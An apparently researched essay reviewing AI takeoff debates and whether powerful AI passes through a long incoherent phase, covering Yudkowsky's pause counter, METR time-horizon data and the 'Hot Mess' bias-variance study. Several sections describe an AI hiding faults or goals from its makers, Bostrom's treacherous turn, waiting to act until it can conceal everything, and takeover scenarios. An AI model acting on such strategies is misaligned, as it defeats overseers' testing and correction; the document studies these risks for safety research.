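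Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Ngo came from their different thresholds for when an AI system matters strategically. Soares described Yudkowsky's dangerous systems as ones able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, which requires considerable coherence. Ngo was asking about weaker systems that might reshape politics or the economy first. Such a system could easily meet Ngo's threshold while still being incoherent by Yudkowsky's standard.

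Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI risk, summed up Yudkowsky's view as a "pit of generality" in the landscape of possible minds. In this picture, an AI that gets close enough to the edge falls in, improving itself until the result is catastrophic. Yudkowsky replied that there was quite a high probability of this happening to an AI that got far enough, unless people had found a way to make it corrigible. He thought the edge was not very far above human level and might be below it. He suggested that the mathematician John von Neumann could very likely get there if he could read his own source code and try out altered copies of himself, though worry about damaging his own goals might slow him down.

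The picture does leave room for an early phase. Tallinn and Yudkowsky separated the fall from a "slide" that comes before it, in which AI becomes steadily stranger and more capable. Yudkowsky thought the slide might take months or even a couple of years. He did more than any other writer to argue that the pre-coherent phase would not matter, but he came close to describing it when he said his views allowed for, but did not require, "weird half-able AGIs [artificial general intelligences] affecting the Earth for an extended period".

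He gave the period little weight because he expected it to end the same way however it went. He also doubted that people would learn much from it. He pointed out that Covid-19 had killed 600,000 Americans and that American institutions had changed very little in response. He expected governments to respond to an AI disaster more by enlarging their budgets than by fixing the cause. This second reason for dismissing the phase would apply even if incoherent AI systems caused serious accidents for years, but it depends on a judgement about politics and has little to do with how AI works.

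Tallinn was not sure the edge of the pit was as sharp as Yudkowsky believed, because evolution had brought humans near it and then left them there for at least ten thousand generations. Yudkowsky answered that evolution may have had no easy next step, or that a species about to build AGI is in fact falling in. Both answers fit the evidence, but so does a gentle slope instead of a sharp edge.

### Using the time while an AI is young

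The classical writers gave early AI some attention. They treated the early phase as a time when people could still act, and some of their safety proposals depended on having that time.

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected early errors to be useful as warnings. He thought an observer should see about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that made the AI unfriendly, and several dozen crashes that wiped out the AI's work before one that did so catastrophically. Several dozen obvious catastrophic failures should then come before one that nobody noticed in the code. He concluded that if observers had never seen an innocent mistake cause a catastrophic failure, they could be fairly confident that none had. He offered no data for these numbers, which were informal guesses. The obvious catastrophic failures are reassuring only if the AI is too weak to do much harm when they occur.

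Yudkowsky immediately described how the sequence could go wrong, in what he called the Nightmare Scenario. A young self-modifying AI makes an innocent error that flattens its whole goal system. This happens before the AI is clever enough to scan its own code for mistakes, but after it is clever enough to hide the problem from its programmers. He gave no reason why an AI should not become able to hide errors before it can repair them.

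He also considered an AI that could do real damage but was not yet intelligent enough to avoid "shooting verself in the foot" ("verself" was his pronoun for an AI). Such an AI is clearly still in the early phase. He advised that it take no dangerous action until better software or hardware arrived, even if it had to wait years. Humans have to take risks to keep up with other humans, he argued, but an AI can be much more cautious. The advice works only if the AI knows how unreliable it is and consistently acts on that knowledge, which a badly incoherent AI might not do.

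Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent" for an AI that suddenly began to improve quickly. A counter records every improvement the system makes to itself, such as a new rule of thumb or a better setting. It might record 1,000 on a normal day. An optional alert goes out if 10,000 build up without a programmer reviewing them. At 50,000, the system stops improving itself and calls for help. If the count still reaches 51,000, the system saves its work and shuts down.

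Suppose the system makes 1,000 improvements on the first day, the daily number doubles every day, and nobody reviews anything. The total reaches 7,000 after three days, so the early alert goes out on day four. The total is 31,000 after five days and would reach 63,000 by the end of the sixth, so the pause comes on day six. Yudkowsky's simpler version, which counts only the improvements made within 24 hours, would take effect on day seven, when the system would make 64,000.

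Yudkowsky wanted the program to check the counter after every improvement, because an hourly check might come too late on a fast machine. A two-week holiday would not set it off, since 14 normal days produce only 14,000 improvements. The counter could still miss a dangerous change because it tracks the number of improvements but not their size, so an AI could become generally intelligent within its first 50,000. He estimated that the design gave 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort.

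A pause of this kind prolongs the early phase, because the system stops improving and stays as incoherent as it was for as long as the programmers need. But the system has to accept the pause. Yudkowsky thought a moderately mature AI might notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and treat this as a fault to correct. He therefore wanted the AI to believe that improving too far without outside guidance could make it less friendly. He admitted he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout.

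Bostrom's motivational scaffolding, the proposal in *Superintelligence* to give a young AI temporary goals and later replace them with permanent ones, uses the same early period for a different purpose. The length of that period matters a great deal to this plan, because if the AI becomes able to resist the replacement before it can understand the permanent goals, there is no good time to make the change. Bostrom therefore discussed limiting the AI's abilities and giving it temporary goals that would make it accept the change, such as deferring to its programmers.

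### The treacherous turn

In the same book, Bostrom explained why people should distrust an AI's early behavior. An AI with harmful goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it no longer has that reason and acts on those goals, a change Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

He set it in a history that begins with clumsy machines. Driverless cars crash now and then, and a military drone misfires. Accidents become rarer as the systems become more intelligent, and the public and the engineers conclude from years of good data that smarter AI is safer AI. They then test an advanced AI in a closed environment, where it behaves perfectly, and let it out. In this story the early phase does matter, because people take a lesson that was true of systems whose accidents came from incompetence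 and apply it to a system competent enough to behave well until it is released.

The treacherous turn does not always require deception. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it does this best by behaving as the sponsor would like. Once it is more capable, it finds that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain works better. Its goal never changed, and its early good behaviour was sincere.

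Deliberate concealment, however, takes a good deal of coherence. The AI has to give the same false impression in every test, whoever is asking and whatever the task. Suppose the makers think it equally likely that their AI is safe or harmful, and that a safe AI passes every test. If a harmful AI also passes every test, fifty passes don't change the odds. If a harmful AI is less consistent and has a 10% chance of failing each test independently, it has only about a 0.5% chance of passing all fifty, and the makers can be more than 99% sure that an AI that does so is safe.

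Incoherence would therefore make an AI's bad aims much easier to detect, but it would also make its good behaviour a less reliable guide to how it would behave later. An AI with conflicting goals may pass its tests honestly and then settle on different goals as it resolves the conflicts, just as Omohundro's traveller could end up with any of three cities as a favourite.

By 2021 Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that an AI would work out that it could gain by taking over before it worked out that it should hide this, perhaps long before. In the meantime, it would plot openly. Its goals might already be perfectly consistent, since what it would lack is an understanding of the people watching it, but its makers would still get a warning, as they would with an incoherent AI.

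He expected developers to waste this early phase. They would probably train the AI until the visible plotting stopped and believe they had fixed the problem, but the training would leave the plots they couldn't detect.

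## What slow, continuous progress changes

The length of the early phase hardly matters if developers would waste it anyway. The case for caring about its length depends on AI improving gradually, which can mean two things. Progress is continuous if no large jump separates successive systems, so intermediate systems exist. It is slow if those systems stay around for a long time.

Suppose again that an AI can affect the fate of the world at a capability of 1 and becomes coherent at 16. A company that doubles its AI's capability every two days makes continuous progress, but its AI goes from 1 to 16 in eight days. A company that spends five years on one model and then goes straight from 0.9 to 20 makes slow progress, but it never has a system that is both powerful and incoherent. A long pre-coherent phase requires small steps with months or years between them.

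Steady progress can also look sudden to people outside the laboratory. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the later takeoff debate, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its climb from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while its climb from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, changes society completely.

### Hanson's thousands of small insights

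Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), by describing an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

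The closest real case he knew was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve itself. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

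Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have succeeded with a few more key ideas, or that even traveling through time to see modern software would have helped him much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of toolmakers and users. If AI is like this, a small project working alone will improve slowly, however clever its central idea is.

Yudkowsky put more weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next version. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs should gain more from their earlier successes than human teams do from theirs.

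Hanson later drew on his nine years as an AI researcher. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) quotes his remark that he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He argued that learning consists of hundreds of separate skills, and that a small team could hardly pull far ahead of everyone else in all of them.

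Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap is wider when a design depends on a few crucial choices, and narrower when information leaks or competitors share standards. Farming and industry spread with much less inequality between winners and losers than the earliest forms of life did, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

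If Hanson is right, the pre-coherent phase would last longer for two reasons. Growth would depend on the work of a whole community, so progress from the first threshold to the second would be slower. Many systems of similar power would also exist at once, and some would still be incoherent after the best became coherent. If the leading AI became coherent in 2030 and cheaper rivals were three years behind, incoherent systems able to do serious damage would still be in use in 2033. Leaks would shorten that delay, though, because a good method for removing inconsistencies could spread as easily as any other method.

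Language models count against part of this picture. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than uploading. In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, refuted Hanson's expectation that different domains would need different systems. One general method had produced a model that could attempt almost anything expressed in text. That weakens Hanson's argument from hundreds of separate skills, but it doesn't show that one project can keep its lead. Whether a project can do that depends more on leaks.

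### Christiano's crossover

Christiano, who had helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, took over as the main defender of gradual progress. In a 2018 essay he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output usually takes about 25 years to double, and doubling it in four would require growth of about 19% a year.

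His basic argument was that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. He thought systems that could make the economy grow by 100% a year would probably come years after somewhat weaker ones that could make it grow by perhaps 50%. A slow takeoff in this sense means that AI transforms the world before superintelligence exists.

A "slow" takeoff can still be fast. Suppose that people produce 100 units of output a year, growing at 3% annually, and AI systems produce 1.4 units, tripling every year. After two years, total output has risen by 17%, compared with 6% from ordinary growth alone. After four years it has more than doubled, and in the fifth year it doubles again. This meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, but a government watching the economy would see a healthy boom for two years and then have about two more before output was doubling annually.

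Christiano also argued that AI self-improvement would start at about the pace of the human progress before it. Suppose human researchers take a year to double an AI's capability, and the AI then takes over the work and doubles its own capability in a week. If its skill at AI research rose continuously, an earlier version would have needed a month, and a version before that would have needed six. Both would already have been faster than the human researchers, so AI should have taken over the work sooner, when it was roughly as fast as they were.

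In an online exchange with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano estimated that at the crossover AI would take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful. Progress would then speed up. He suggested that once AI had made all research in a field twice as fast, it might double the speed again after six months, and then after another three. If that pattern continued, four doublings would take a little over eleven months, and all later doublings combined would take less than one more month. His argument rules out a takeoff from human pace to superintelligence in a week, but it allows one that ends within a year or two of the crossover.

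However, he thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds. A law or a company's security rules could keep AI out of the research. The AI would keep improving while people did the work, so by the time they let it help, it might be far faster than they were.

On Christiano's view, the incoherent phase is longer mostly because it starts earlier. He expects AI to become important to the economy, and probably to armies, while it is still much weaker than Yudkowsky's world-conquering system. Systems at that lower strategic threshold have to improve more before they become coherent, and at first they improve at a human pace.

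### Power without a plan

An incoherent AI can gain power without seeking it, because people will give it work if it is useful. In a slow takeoff, they have years to do this. An electricity company might let an AI sell spare generating capacity to cut costs and also let it decide how much capacity to hold in reserve. The AI could do each job well by the company's own measures and still leave the grid short of power on the hottest day of the year, causing a blackout it had not planned.

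Harm from incoherent actions tends to add up more slowly than harm done on purpose. Suppose an AI takes 10,000 small actions, each pushing the world one unit in some direction. If they all serve one goal, the total push is 10,000 units. If each is equally likely to push either way, most of them cancel out, and the typical total is about 100 units (the square root of 10,000). This canceling doesn't help when a single action, such as releasing a dangerous virus, is enough to cause a disaster.

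People could learn from these accidents if they had time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* lists the advantages of a slow takeoff: the danger becomes obvious before it is extreme, researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments can get involved. Nobody has to solve every technical problem in advance. But the essay also points out that nobody would control the process, because ordinary politics and competition between companies would settle most of it.

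People might also learn too little from early accidents. A company whose AI keeps undoing its own work will try to make it more consistent, because that is the fault customers complain about. Years of such fixes could make the AI coherent without showing whether the goals it had settled on were good, which is the most dangerous question.

AI itself might help answer that question, since a long phase gives researchers capable assistants that are too inconsistent to sustain a deception. Recent evidence on how useful these assistants would be is mixed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI, a typical task in safety research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical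 arguments.

AI has helped much more with making AI more capable than with making it safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR report on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and thought AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. Computers can check whether a program runs or a model scores higher, but it takes judgement to tell whether a safety test measures the right thing. If this difference persists, AI will shorten the incoherent phase faster than it helps people use that time for safety work.

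### How weak the pressure towards coherence may be

A long phase also gives the pressures towards coherence more time to work. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in 2022 that these pressures may be weaker than the classical argument assumes. Companies want AI that gets things done, and a system can do that without one consistent set of goals. It might pursue a goal well in familiar situations, follow habits in others, and never combine its aims into a single ranking of outcomes. People would buy such a system, and its owners would have little reason to pay to make it fully consistent.

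Grace also doubted that an incoherent system's attempts to correct itself would necessarily make it more coherent. Her example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict in how it compares oranges with pears and responds by valuing them equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, and it now values bananas, oranges and pears the same. Its preferences are therefore still circular, and the agent is no more coherent than before. She thought repairs like this were probably rarer than helpful ones, but was unsure how much rarer.

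Unlike the earlier objection, in which new abilities bring new faults, this example gives the agent no new faults. Its repairs fail because it makes them using the same circular preferences that caused the problem. An agent that could see the whole circle of preferences would avoid the mistake, and a more capable agent is more likely to see it, so the example applies best to a system that compares only two options at a time.

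Grace's argument lengthens the phase more when growth is steady than when it accelerates. Suppose weak pressure raises the coherence threshold from 16 times the strategic threshold to 256 times, which is four more doublings. If capability doubles once a year, the phase lasts eight years instead of four. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the extra four add only about three weeks to a phase of eleven months. Weak pressure therefore matters a great deal in a world like Hanson's but very little at the end of a takeoff like Christiano's, unless it is so weak that systems never become coherent.

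### Ordinary growth and a sudden end

Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's economic forecast in the 2021 exchange. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, with no period of spectacular growth in between. One reason was that regulation can delay self-driving cars and automated house-building for years after the technology works, but an AI that intends to take over would not wait for government approval.

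Concealment was another reason to expect sudden changes in behaviour despite continuous progress. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a motive to wait until it can hide everything, and then to act. Its behaviour would change all at once even if its ability to hide rose smoothly. The argument assumes an AI consistent enough to wait, so it describes the end of the pre-coherent phase better than the middle.

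Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Returning to the example of nuclear piles, Yudkowsky replied that a pile in which each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones behaves very differently from one in which it leads to 1.001. After ten thousand generations, the weaker reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size, and the stronger one has grown about 22,000-fold.

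The numbers also support Christiano's view. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, the reaction needs nearly 700 generations to double. It is explosive because each generation of neutrons takes a fraction of a second. If a generation of AI took three months to train, a process with the same factor would take more than 170 years to double. A small step past break-even produces a fast takeoff only if each generation is short or the gains soon rise well above break-even.

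They also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a modest change in design can unlock a very wide range of abilities. Christiano answered that natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so an easy improvement could go unused for a long time. He argued that AI companies do select for usefulness and would find such an improvement early. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares the chimpanzees to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales jump suddenly when it sets one up, but few companies that care about profit make that mistake.

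Even the human case had intermediate stages. About seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. The same essay applies that proportion to the history of AI since 1955 and gets about one year, though it calls the comparison forced. A year would be short by Christiano's standards but much longer than the classical forecast of "weeks or hours".

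In 2022, Soares described a related possibility, the "sharp left turn". He expected AI's abilities at some point to begin carrying over to fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, much as people reached the Moon although none of their ancestors had been selected for rocket design. He did not expect the properties that had made earlier versions safe to carry over as well. Developers might study weaker systems for a decade and still find that their methods failed once a system's abilities began to generalize this way.

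The turn could follow a long phase of incoherence, as long as that phase ended abruptly. The turn would mainly make what people had learned during that phase less useful. Smooth progress so far is only weak evidence against a turn that is supposed to come late. Suppose someone starts out thinking the turn is 50% likely. They also think progress up to now was certain to be smooth if no turn is coming, and 80% likely to be smooth if one is. After seeing smooth progress, they should still think the turn is 44% likely.

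Slow, continuous progress is compatible with the claim that AI will already be coherent when it becomes powerful enough to matter. AI could take a century to become dangerous and still be fully coherent by then. Slow progress might even strengthen the "highly optimized" thesis, because developers would have more time to remove inconsistencies first. Continuity affects the claim only if it changes how powerful AI must be to matter strategically. The merely very powerful systems Christiano describes are more likely to be both important and incoherent than a system that can design nanotechnology and take over the world.

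### What has happened since 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano made some predictions in 2021 that have since been tested. OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes computer code. Yudkowsky thought it was surprisingly capable and had appeared suddenly. Christiano thought it was still nearly useless. He predicted that coding assistants would improve gradually, and that they would be speeding up programming very significantly well before anything catastrophic happened.

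Christiano was right about coding assistants. METR's estimate for Anthropic also suggests that the field is close to a milestone he described in the same exchange, when AI doubles the combined ability of people and AI to make further AI progress. Yudkowsky has so far been closer on the economy. AI can now do long and difficult technical work, but world output is still growing by a few per cent a year, far below the 19% a year that Christiano's four-year doubling would require.

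In 2021, Yudkowsky called the generality of language models "weirdly shallow" and judged GPT-3 less deeply general than a chimpanzee. He allowed that systems unlike humans might come first and "hang around for a few years", and said that if GPT-3 counted as one, that period had already begun and had done little good. In a March 2023 interview, he said GPT-4 had got further than he had thought this approach would go. He had treated a period of useful but uneven AI as a side issue, and it has now lasted longer than some of the takeoffs he argued about.

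### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, gives a rough estimate of the pace. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

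Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over twenty months. That is close to METR's figure, although the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact. The pace used to be slower. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run trend at one doubling every six or seven months, which pointed to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would reach that horizon in about September 2027.

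If capability rose in proportion to time horizon, a sixteenfold increase from the strategic threshold to the coherence threshold would take 14.4 months, compared with more than two years at the older pace. If that increase started today, by the end models would complete tasks that take a person about two and a half working months. Nobody knows whether either threshold falls in this range, so the 14.4-month figure shows only how quickly AI now makes a sixteenfold gain.

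There are several reasons to treat time horizon as a rough stand-in for capability:

- It measures how much human work a model can replace, not how long the model can run unattended. Models usually finish these tasks much faster than people do.
- A 50% success rate is far too low for some jobs. METR noted that work which is hard to check and has to be reliable may need a rate of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile.
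- Horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer than for software. For making coffee in the real world, the horizon of one 2025 model was about two minutes.
- Equal multiples are not always equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks that take a person two minutes and those that take thirty. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

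The individual time-horizon estimates are also very uncertain. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of under two hours to more than twenty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of accounting for errors in how long the tasks were thought to take humans. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

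The doubling time matters more for the length of the phase. An error that made every horizon 2.3 times too long would make a model appear to cross both the coherence threshold and the strategic threshold about four months early, so the time between them would stay the same.

A difference in growth rates would be more serious, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that there is one. He compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was widening. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 equals a year and a half of progress. If AI is improving more slowly at messy everyday work than at METR's tasks, a phase measured by that work would last longer than 14.4 months.

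A fast takeoff could still shorten the period in which AI systems stay incoherent. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the conclusion that AI will soon do all AI research from the conclusion that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. METR's findings about Anthropic moved him strongly towards the first but only moderately towards the second, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research.

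### Christiano in 2026

Christiano's own forecasts show how short a gradual takeoff could be. He opened a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.

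A few days later, he gave higher odds in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, and he thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. These are one expert's judgements, but he did more than anyone else to argue that takeoff would be slow.

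Under Christiano's 2018 definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027 and doubled world output within a year, there would almost certainly not have been a four-year doubling first. The takeoff would therefore count as fast, even if every model along the way had been only a little better than the last. Christiano had always allowed for a fast takeoff, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* put his estimate of its probability at about a third.

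A takeover of the kind he described also requires AI systems that act together, or at least consistently, long enough to defeat everyone who opposes them. If such a takeover happened within three years, and today's systems can already affect the fate of the world, the pre-coherent phase would have less than three years left. It could last much longer if AI became more capable without becoming more consistent.

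## Whether more capable systems are more coherent

Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure whether AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable. If they do, the measurements might show how near current systems are to the end of the pre-coherent phase. The results seem to conflict, partly because researchers have used the word "coherence" for different properties:

- Consistency of stated preferences: whether a model's answers fit one ranking when a researcher asks it to choose between many pairs of outcomes.
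- Repeatability of errors: whether a model that gets a task wrong makes the same mistake on every attempt.
- Steady pursuit of goals: whether a model keeps working towards the same end throughout a long task, and from one task to the next.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A calculator with a faulty key makes the same error every time but has no preferences. A man may tell his doctor every year that he values his health more than cigarettes and still keep smoking. The classical writers were concerned with the steady pursuit of goals, which is the hardest of these properties to measure.

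### Sohl-Dickstein's survey

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published a blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, proposing that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He thought fears of a misaligned superintelligence rested on an untested assumption that it would be "supercoherent", or much more coherent than any person or institution. He doubted this because humans seem to be the cleverest creatures on Earth, yet they constantly sabotage themselves.

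Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up a list of 60 entities, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five raters sorted the list by intelligence, and six sorted it by coherence. One person took two of these roles, but nobody sorted the list both ways. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis.

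Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This held among living creatures, among institutions and among machine-learning models. The raters also considered the models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. It asked both how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining mess. Readers objected that the first part favours anything simple. An oak tree may seem coherent because it is easy to describe, but a thirsty oak in a box would not pull a lever to get water, whereas a rat might. An amoeba can do so few things that it can hardly contradict itself.

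The institutions raise a separate problem, because an organisation that is neither clever nor well run rarely becomes famous enough to be listed. Those that do become famous may have succeeded through one quality or the other, so the two qualities could look opposed on the list even if they are unrelated in general.

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot study and acknowledged another possible weakness, that people may rate clever entities as incoherent because they do not understand those entities' plans. He also pointed out that a less coherent system could still be more effective. He treated effective capability as roughly a system's total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 100 that applies half of it has an effective capability of 50, while one with a capability of 1,000 that applies only a fifth has 200. A system could therefore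 become less coherent and still reach the strategic threshold.

If the raters were right, the pre-coherent phase could last indefinitely, because AI would become less coherent as it became more intelligent. But the survey recorded the impressions of 11 people, who ranked models from early 2023. Sohl-Dickstein wrote that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, people should worry more about AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal.

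### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that measured how AI systems fail. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes.

Error incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model answers 7 on half its attempts and 9 on the rest. Its average answer is 8, 2 too low, so its squared bias is 4. Each answer is 1 away from that average, so its variance is 1. Its total error, the mean of the squared misses, is 5, so its error incoherence is 1/5, or 0.2.

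A better model might have a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 0.5, for a total error of 1.5. Its answers are less scattered than the first model's, but its error incoherence rises to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, because bias has fallen faster than variance. A rise in this measure therefore does not mean that a model has become more erratic.

Multiple-choice questions need another formula, because option A is no nearer to option B than to option D. Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models to give each option a probability, and measured error by the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives the right one 80% on one attempt and 20% on the next. The average error is 0.92, of which 0.69 is bias, since the two attempts average to an even guess, and 0.22 is variance. Error incoherence, the share of error that is variance, is about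 0.24. If the model had given 99% and then 1%, error incoherence would be 0.70, so the measure depends on how confident the model is when its attempts disagree.

The team ran four kinds of test:

| Test | What the model does | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on advanced science and general knowledge | Probability missing from the correct option |
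| SWE-bench | Fixes faults in real software through a series of actions | Checks that the finished code fails |
| Model-Written Evals | Answers questions about its own attitudes, such as whether it would accept changes to its objectives | Departure from the intended answer |
| Synthetic optimiser | Imitates, one step at a time, a program that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface | Distance from the lowest point |

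The team did the research in the summer of 2025. The leading models it tested were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. To study the effect of model size, the team used Qwen3, a family of openly available models that share a design and have up to 32 billion parameters. The team usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the synthetic test, it trained its own small models.

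### Results by length, difficulty and size

On every test, models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. When asked repeatedly about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the *same* question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less repeatable. The team found the same in software tasks when they split attempts by number of actions.

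Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more repeatable on easy questions. On the hardest questions, however, error incoherence stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy.

In the synthetic test, larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance. The team interpreted this as the models learning the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Every model's error incoherence also rose as it took more steps using its own predictions.

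The team found two ways to make errors more repeatable. Setting a model to reason for longer helped slightly in most cases, though the effect was much smaller than that of natural variation in reasoning length. Averaging several answers helped more, because it divides the variance by the number of answers. In the first numerical example, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 1 to 0.25 and the error incoherence from 0.2 to about 0.06. Averaging works poorly for actions, because a company cannot average four emails to a customer after an AI has sent one of them.

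In a blog post about the results, Hägele and colleagues suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They also expected more capable systems to take on longer and harder tasks, where errors are least repeatable. If error incoherence were the right measure of coherence, larger models alone would not end the pre-coherent phase, at least for hard tasks.

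### Disputes over the measure

RobertM (2026), writing on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, denied that Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper measures the kind of incoherence that matters. His post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, accused the team of switching between its technical definition of "incoherence" and the ordinary meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error incoherence of almost 1, even though it hardly ever went wrong. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, with a score of 0.

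The two meanings can differ widely on the software test. Suppose a model's code passes a particular check with probability *p*. Its total error on that check is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error incoherence on a single check is variance divided by total error, which equals *p*, the success rate. A model that improves from 50% to 90% therefore becomes more "incoherent" by this definition.

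Across many checks, error incoherence adds information to the average score. A model that always passes five checks and always fails another five has an error incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each of the ten half the time has the same average score but an error incoherence of 0.5. The comparison of long and short attempts is therefore informative, because their scores were similar and only the pattern of failures differed.

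RobertM also thought the team had emphasised the results that supported its argument. Gemma 3, another family of models in the study, became less incoherent with size on four out of five groups of questions, and only slightly more incoherent on the hardest group. RobertM argued that a small model in the synthetic test misses the lowest point because it lacks the ability to reach it, which is little evidence about whether a capable AI would want the wrong thing.

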